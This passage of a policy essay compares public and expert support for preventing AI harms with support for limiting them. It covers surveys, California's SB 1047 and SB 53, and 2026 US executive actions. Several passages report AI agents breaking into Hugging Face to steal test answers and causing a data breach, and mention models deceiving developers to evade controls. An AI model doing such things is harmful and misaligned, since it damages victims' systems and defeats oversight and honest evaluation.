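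A bigger problem for the central claim is that the two sides' forecasts overlapped substantially for the next few years, the period the policies would cover, even though they disagreed sharply about the long run. That overlap is why no dispute emerged at the workshop, and it may also be why the two sides agreed on near-term policy. A better test would need people who disagree about what will happen in the years when a policy would be in effect.

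One such pair, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 team and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for strong AGI had been 2030 a year earlier, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil doubted that better AI could produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months without much more computing power or data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

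Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Both thought society needed a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might later need a treaty on superintelligence, which would be a preventive measure. They disagreed about another step towards prevention, slowing AI development. Erdil thought it was too early for a pause, whereas Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially. Their forecasts differed by a factor of at most about five, far less than the hundredfold gap between the worried participants and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

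### What AI experts support

People who write a list of agreed policies choose who takes part and which policies to discuss. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to the AI employees' call to pace the frontier. A list like this proposes policies that people could agree on, but it takes a survey to find out whether they do.

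In an early survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts at AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups whether laboratories trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with every practice. Ninety-eight per cent agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous abilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to make it misbehave.

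All five count as prevention if the loss event is defined as harm to the public. No damage-limiting measure could have been much more popular, because only 2% of the experts didn't agree with these five. A survey in which nearly everyone agrees with nearly everything can't show which measures people would still support if they had to pay for them or give something up.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. About 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did then. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a finding by AI Impacts, the organisation behind that survey, that roughly 40% of researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

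Together these figures suggest that many researchers with low forecasts also support prevention. Even if everyone in the worried 40% wanted more safety research, they would account for only 40 of the 70 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the 60% with lower forecasts, so at least half of that group wanted more safety research. This calculation is rough, because not every researcher answered every question.

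*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Either way, a survey that recruits mostly from the AI safety field will find more concern than one that recruits from AI research as a whole.

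Agreement is much weaker on specific restrictions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about AI that might have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain. More of the public (59%) than of the researchers (46%) thought such systems would be especially dangerous to humanity. In both groups, most people (70% of the public and 78% of the researchers) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them.

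Among the public, 66% wanted regulation immediately, while the researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a ban, while 41% of the public opposed it and 31% supported it. All of these measures would be prevention if the loss event is harm to people, but support ranged from a large majority to a minority, depending heavily on how restrictive the measure was.

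### What economists support

Measures that limit damage can differ just as much in popularity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reported a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey covered economic policy rather than safety, but the distinction between preventing harm and limiting the damage still applies. If AI takes people's jobs, then retraining, a basic income and a guaranteed job all limit the damage.

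Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining programmes focused on AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, though all three measures limit damage from the same event. Retraining is a targeted policy, while a basic income or a job guarantee would change the economy much more broadly. The public supported both the targeted and the broad policies.

The economists and the public made similar main forecasts. The median person in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. People with similar forecasts can therefore want very different policies, presumably because they also disagree about what the government should do and whether it would do it well. People with very different forecasts can probably also agree on a policy. For example, two of them might both support hospital backups because they trust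 the government to pay for them sensibly.

Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more within each group than between groups. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they had different views about how soon it would arrive. A survey that sorted people only by when they expect powerful AI would miss much of this disagreement.

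### What the public supports

Polls suggest that prevention is popular with the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that most of the public favours regulating AI, and that concern about its risks seems to have grown.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Seventy-two per cent thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety. That autumn, a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for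 limits on AI, so this result should be read with some caution because of its choice of question, but Gallup also found majority support for safety rules.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. So two groups with very different expectations gave almost the same answer about regulation, which is mostly a form of prevention.

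Pollsters seem to have asked much less about preparing for emergencies. One exception is a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That power could limit damage from a product already hurting people, or prevent damage from one that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The survey doesn't show how many people would also accept several days without electricity or pay higher taxes for food reserves.

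The wording of a question can also inflate support, because some people agree with whatever statement they see. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly deals with this. One of its three statements about slowing down AI opposed regulation that slows AI, so anyone who agreed with all three would cancel out some of their own support. But its three statements about banning smarter-than-human AI, the largest data centres and sentient machines were all in favour of the bans. Comparing support for slowing and banning could therefore make bans look more popular than they are. All six statements were about prevention, so the answers can't show whether people would rather limit damage.

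These polls weaken the strong version of the claim, because a measure that limits damage would have to exceed 80% support, which is already very high. But none of the polls tested a comparable way of limiting damage, so they don't refute the claim.

### A survey that could test the claim

None of the surveys above compares support for both kinds of measure among people with different estimates of the risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close. Before studying which kinds of regulation people prefer, the researchers asked them to rate AI from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). They also asked how predictable AI's consequences are, whether AI requires regulation, and whether their country should work with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty. The last question is useful because someone may oppose an AI treaty for reasons unrelated to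 AI.

But answers to the risk question aren't forecasts. One person may answer 6 for fear of losing a job and another for fear of extinction, and they could want quite different measures.

A better study could borrow the method of Karger and colleagues, who asked the same people to forecast AI's progress, predict the effects of six policies and say which ones they supported. Each person would first estimate the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2035, and the chance that it causes one that kills a tenth of humanity by then. People who have no idea often answer 50%, so it would help to offer a range of odds from one in two to one in a million.

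Everyone would then rate measures that cost about the same and restrict people to a similar degree. The examples below treat harm to many people as the loss event, and the sums are invented.

| Prevention | Damage limitation | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million a year for alignment research | $200 million a year for hospital backups | Taxpayers |
| AI developers must pay for outside tests before release | Power companies must pay for yearly drills without AI | Companies |
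| The government may stop the training of a model that fails a safety test | The government may disconnect a data centre whose AI is already hurting people | AI companies and their customers |

Researchers should tell half of the respondents that the measures protect against AI disasters and the other half that they protect against disasters in general, because in the climate surveys, adding a few words about the cause of extreme weather removed most of Republicans' preference for adaptation. Respondents should also estimate how well each measure would work, because a sceptic who rejects hospital backups may think disasters are unlikely or may think the backups would fail.

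Suppose that, among people who put the risk of the larger disaster above 10%, 85% support the alignment grants and 80% support the hospital backups. Among sceptics, who put the risk below 0.1%, 45% support the grants and 65% support the backups. The weak version of the claim would hold for this pair of measures because most people in both groups support the backups. The strong version would also hold because support for the backups is only 15 percentage points lower among the sceptics, while support for the grants is 40 points lower. If 75% of the sceptics supported the grants and 70% supported the backups, the weak version would still hold, but the strong version would fail because support for both measures would be 10 points lower among the sceptics.

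If each person rated only one measure, the study would need about 800 people in each of the four combinations of forecast and measure to detect a ten-point difference between the two falls in support. Few studies could recruit that many superforecasters or AI experts, so these participants should each rate both measures in a pair.

### Accepting a measure and putting it first

Even a survey like this could find wide acceptance of a measure that few people consider urgent. Suppose researchers ask 50 optimists and 50 pessimists about hospital backups and alignment grants, and get the invented results below.

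| | Accept backups | Accept grants | Would fund backups first | Would fund grants first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 50 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Pessimists | 45 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 95 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

More people accept the backups, but more would fund the grants first. A politician who wanted to avoid opposition would choose the backups, while one with money for a single programme might choose the grants. Researchers could find out how far people's acceptance of backups extends to funding them by asking people to divide a fixed budget, and then one twice as large. If the pessimists spent all the extra money on alignment, their support for backups would be real but limited.

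The people who wrote the joint article disagree about priorities in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience ahead of nonproliferation. The AI 2027 team calls its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the AI Futures Project describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan as slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kapoor and Narayanan also want transparency and less concentrated power. But they think these measures can largely replace restrictions on AI development, while the AI 2027 team wants them alongside a long delay.

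Wide acceptance may not lead to action. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers had support from both sides but had not yet produced concrete US federal action. They suspect that resilience policies are hard to carry out because Congress has to provide money and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fairer.

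*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The experts were split on who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few actors and 54% dozens. But more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

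## What governments and companies have adopted

If people with different forecasts agree on limiting the damage of AI failures, governments should have found those measures easier to adopt than prevention, but what they have done only partly fits that prediction. Most of the new laws make companies disclose information, which can serve either aim. The US government has also restricted AI models while denying that it requires licences, and governments have spent little on resilience.

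### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote two bills about catastrophic risks from AI. The first, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

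The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed the second bill, *California SB 53* (2025). In the last column of the table, the loss event is harm to many people.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Type of measure |
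|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers and operators of large computing clusters must be able to shut models down promptly | None | Prevention if the shutdown comes in time, otherwise consequence-reducing |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | Prevention |
| Safety plans | Required before training, with a duty to take reasonable care | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it | Mostly prevention |
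| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | The plan must describe any use of outside assessors | Prevention |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Both |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who manage serious risks | Mostly prevention |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation | Prevention, as a deterrent |

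The shutdown requirement was the closest thing to damage limitation in either bill. Developers would have had to consider whether switching a model off could disrupt critical infrastructure, which also worries people who plan for loss of control. The requirement covered only copies under a developer's control, so it wouldn't have applied to open-weight models that other people had already downloaded. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. It makes large developers describe how they would respond to a serious incident but lets them choose the response.

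SB 53's penalties are also smaller than those proposed in SB 1047. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $30 million for a later one. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

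### Who opposed the bills, and why

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

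Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta argued that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small businesses use and that it relied on standards that didn't exist.

Meta and OpenAI were among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, and OpenAI warned Newsom about duplicative and burdensome rules, according to Government Technology. Both companies were friendlier after he signed it. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that Meta called the law "a positive step". Some trade groups had urged a veto, while Anthropic had supported the bill.

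California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. A State Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

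The requirements that remained were mostly ones leading companies had already promised to meet. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the voluntary commitments of companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one, but a ban on releasing a risky model could cost it billions of dollars.

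SB 1047 and SB 53 are a poor test of whether damage limitation is easier to adopt than prevention. SB 53 restricted companies much less than SB 1047, which probably explains why it became law. Neither bill funded backups, hospital security or emergency power, so we can't infer from their outcomes how popular such measures would have been.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting should be the easiest measure for both sides of the AI debate to accept, and several governments have adopted it. But California decided that the first major incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

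SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event. Two of them involve death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. Developers will therefore often not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody under this law.

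SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, covering any that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own or important controls failed. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, though OpenAI could have argued that stealing the answers to a test didn't increase the risk of mass casualties. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That definition is narrow. It would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that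 shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

Even with a perfect definition of an incident, both bills would have the developer report to a California authority rather than to the victim. Telling the victim first would do more to limit the damage. SB 53 lets the state forward reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. If the Medicare breach had counted as an incident under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-August, almost four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The report would have helped Australia only if someone in California had passed it on.

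The European Union's AI Act also combines reporting with prevention. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests sending a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The same part of the Act requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks they pose to society. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Some of the experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute thought this power would lead to the first government restriction on a model's release.

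New York and Illinois have followed California with laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and letting the government check their claims. That evidence has to include the incidents that matter, but the first version of SB 53 did not count them.

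### Resilience in federal policy

The Trump administration has been sceptical of AI regulation, but it has often endorsed resilience. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told federal agencies to add AI to their procedures for responding to cyber incidents and proposed a centre where companies and government could share warnings about AI-related threats. It also called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

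This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, since an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI still accepted measures that pessimists also support. But DNA screening counts as prevention if the harm in question is an epidemic, and the proposal didn't cover buyers without federal funding.

In June 2026 an executive order combined resilience with a mild form of prevention. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

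The defensive part of the order requires the Treasury, working with two security agencies, to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. One of those agencies, CISA, must also issue binding instructions to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, the clearinghouse was due by 2 July and would serve sectors including healthcare, banking and utilities.

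The order also created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to AI models. The government would use a classified test to decide which models had especially advanced hacking abilities. It could then examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to trusted partners, who would use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

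Early access seems to have been harder to agree on than the clearinghouse. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the earlier draft and the signed order, both in the section on early access. The signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and gave the commerce secretary a role. The clearinghouse seems to have changed little in the same negotiation.

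This may be the best evidence for the strong version of the claim, because the same president approved both parts on the same day. But the clearinghouse placed no restrictions on AI companies, while early access could delay their products. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the president's preference was for limiting damage or for leaving companies alone.

### Restrictions without a licensing law

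On 12 June, ten days after saying it was not introducing mandatory licensing, the government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

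Few people had expected the government to act so soon. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed two days before the directive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The Anthropic directive didn't count because the models were already public, but it affected users in much the same way.

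The White House had said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. By mid-October it had still not published the framework for early access, so outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to see the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

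These events count against the idea that prevention is always harder to adopt. The export directive was a form of nonproliferation, and it appears to have met two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria for extraordinary measures, since it bypassed normal lawmaking and restricted a company that makes a tool instead of the people who might misuse it. But the government could impose the restriction without persuading anyone, so the directive is little evidence of whether people would agree to one.

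The restriction also made the models unavailable for only 19 days, whereas SB 53 remains in force unless legislators or a court remove it. The same official who imposes such a restriction can lift it, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants protection that outlasts a single administration.

The uncertainty was bad for companies too. By late June, some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). If companies come to see clear rules as the alternative to unpredictable orders, they may support laws they would have fought in 2024.

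On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Both measures are mostly preventive if the loss event is harm to the public. Compulsory yearly audits were one of the main requirements in SB 1047, and two years after its veto some of the bill's largest opponents had agreed to a voluntary version.

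### Why restrictions can be easier than resilience

Three weeks before the export directive, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a government might find restrictions tempting because resilience requires many decision-makers to work together, which they call polycentric governance. Resilience also requires money from Congress, early-warning systems, and a way to get information to the hospitals and utilities that need it. They think decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the US government bad at this.

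The government may need only one order to impose a restriction, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that policymakers would be forced into harsher and less effective measures unless they invested heavily in resilience.

The events of June fit this explanation well, but California's experience suggests that it is incomplete. Putting the burden on a few companies makes a restriction attractive to the public but also gives those companies a strong reason to fight it. They had months to lobby Newsom and the legislature in 2024, and much less chance to influence a directive that took effect immediately. Restrictions may therefore be easier than resilience for a president acting alone, and harder for a legislature that has to listen to the companies.

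Some resilience doesn't depend on Congress. The clearinghouse needed only a presidential order, at least on paper, and Jackson argues that companies, cities and states can also build resilience, as local governments did in civil defence and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hardest part is probably paying for thousands of separate organisations to replace old systems, because a president can order a federal agency to install an update but can't give every rural hospital the money for new computers.

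### Pledges and spending

Governments have set aside little money specifically for AI resilience. In May 2024 Britain announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which includes protecting the institutions and infrastructure that AI might disrupt, and the first round offered up to £4 million. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, which is preventive, with help from partners that included AI companies. Comparing the two programmes is fairer than most comparisons of resilience and prevention because neither restricts anybody. The alignment fund was larger, which counts against the strong version of the claim, though one country's research budget is weak evidence.

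The largest figure is a pledge, which can protect people only once the money is spent. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money. If only 1% went to resilience, that would be $250 million, more than forty times the first round of British grants.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The credits can pay for finding flaws but not for volunteers' wages, and by May the main bottleneck was the number of people available to check and repair the flaws. A programme's headline figure can therefore be much larger than its contribution to the work where resources are scarcest.

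Total spending on resilience is hard to calculate because ordinary security budgets pay for much of the same protection. If a hospital replaces its old servers to keep out criminals, it also becomes harder for an AI agent to break into, but no one records the cost as AI safety. This probably makes spending on resilience look lower than it is. A government could also claim to be preparing for AI by relabelling money it already planned to spend.

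### What Congress could show

Agreement in principle has predicted disclosure rules fairly well and spending poorly. Transparency and incident reporting have wide support, cost governments little, and are now law in three US states and the EU. Many people also support better protection for hospitals and power grids, but little new funding has followed. The most forceful US restriction of 2026 went ahead without any agreement.

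The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could provide a better test, because it can fund resilience and restrict AI companies. Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump can veto their bills, so most new laws will need some support from each side. Separate votes on a grant programme for hospitals and a bill requiring AI models to be tested before release would provide the most useful evidence. If both parties supported the grants but split over the tests, that would favour the strong version. A vote on alignment grants of the same size would show whether the parties were just avoiding restrictions.

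How much money Congress provides for a programme matters more than its vote to authorise it, because it often makes the two decisions in separate laws. To use invented figures, it could authorise $500 million a year for hospital security and then provide only $50 million. If it also passed a testing law, Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation would look right, because legislators would have found it easier to put a burden on companies than to pay for defences. If it provided the full amount, the neglect of resilience so far would look more like a delay.

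Another break-in would make the test harder to interpret. OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, so a serious attack in 2027 might persuade Congress to pass both bills at once. Researchers would then have trouble telling whether legislators had agreed all along or had acted out of fear.
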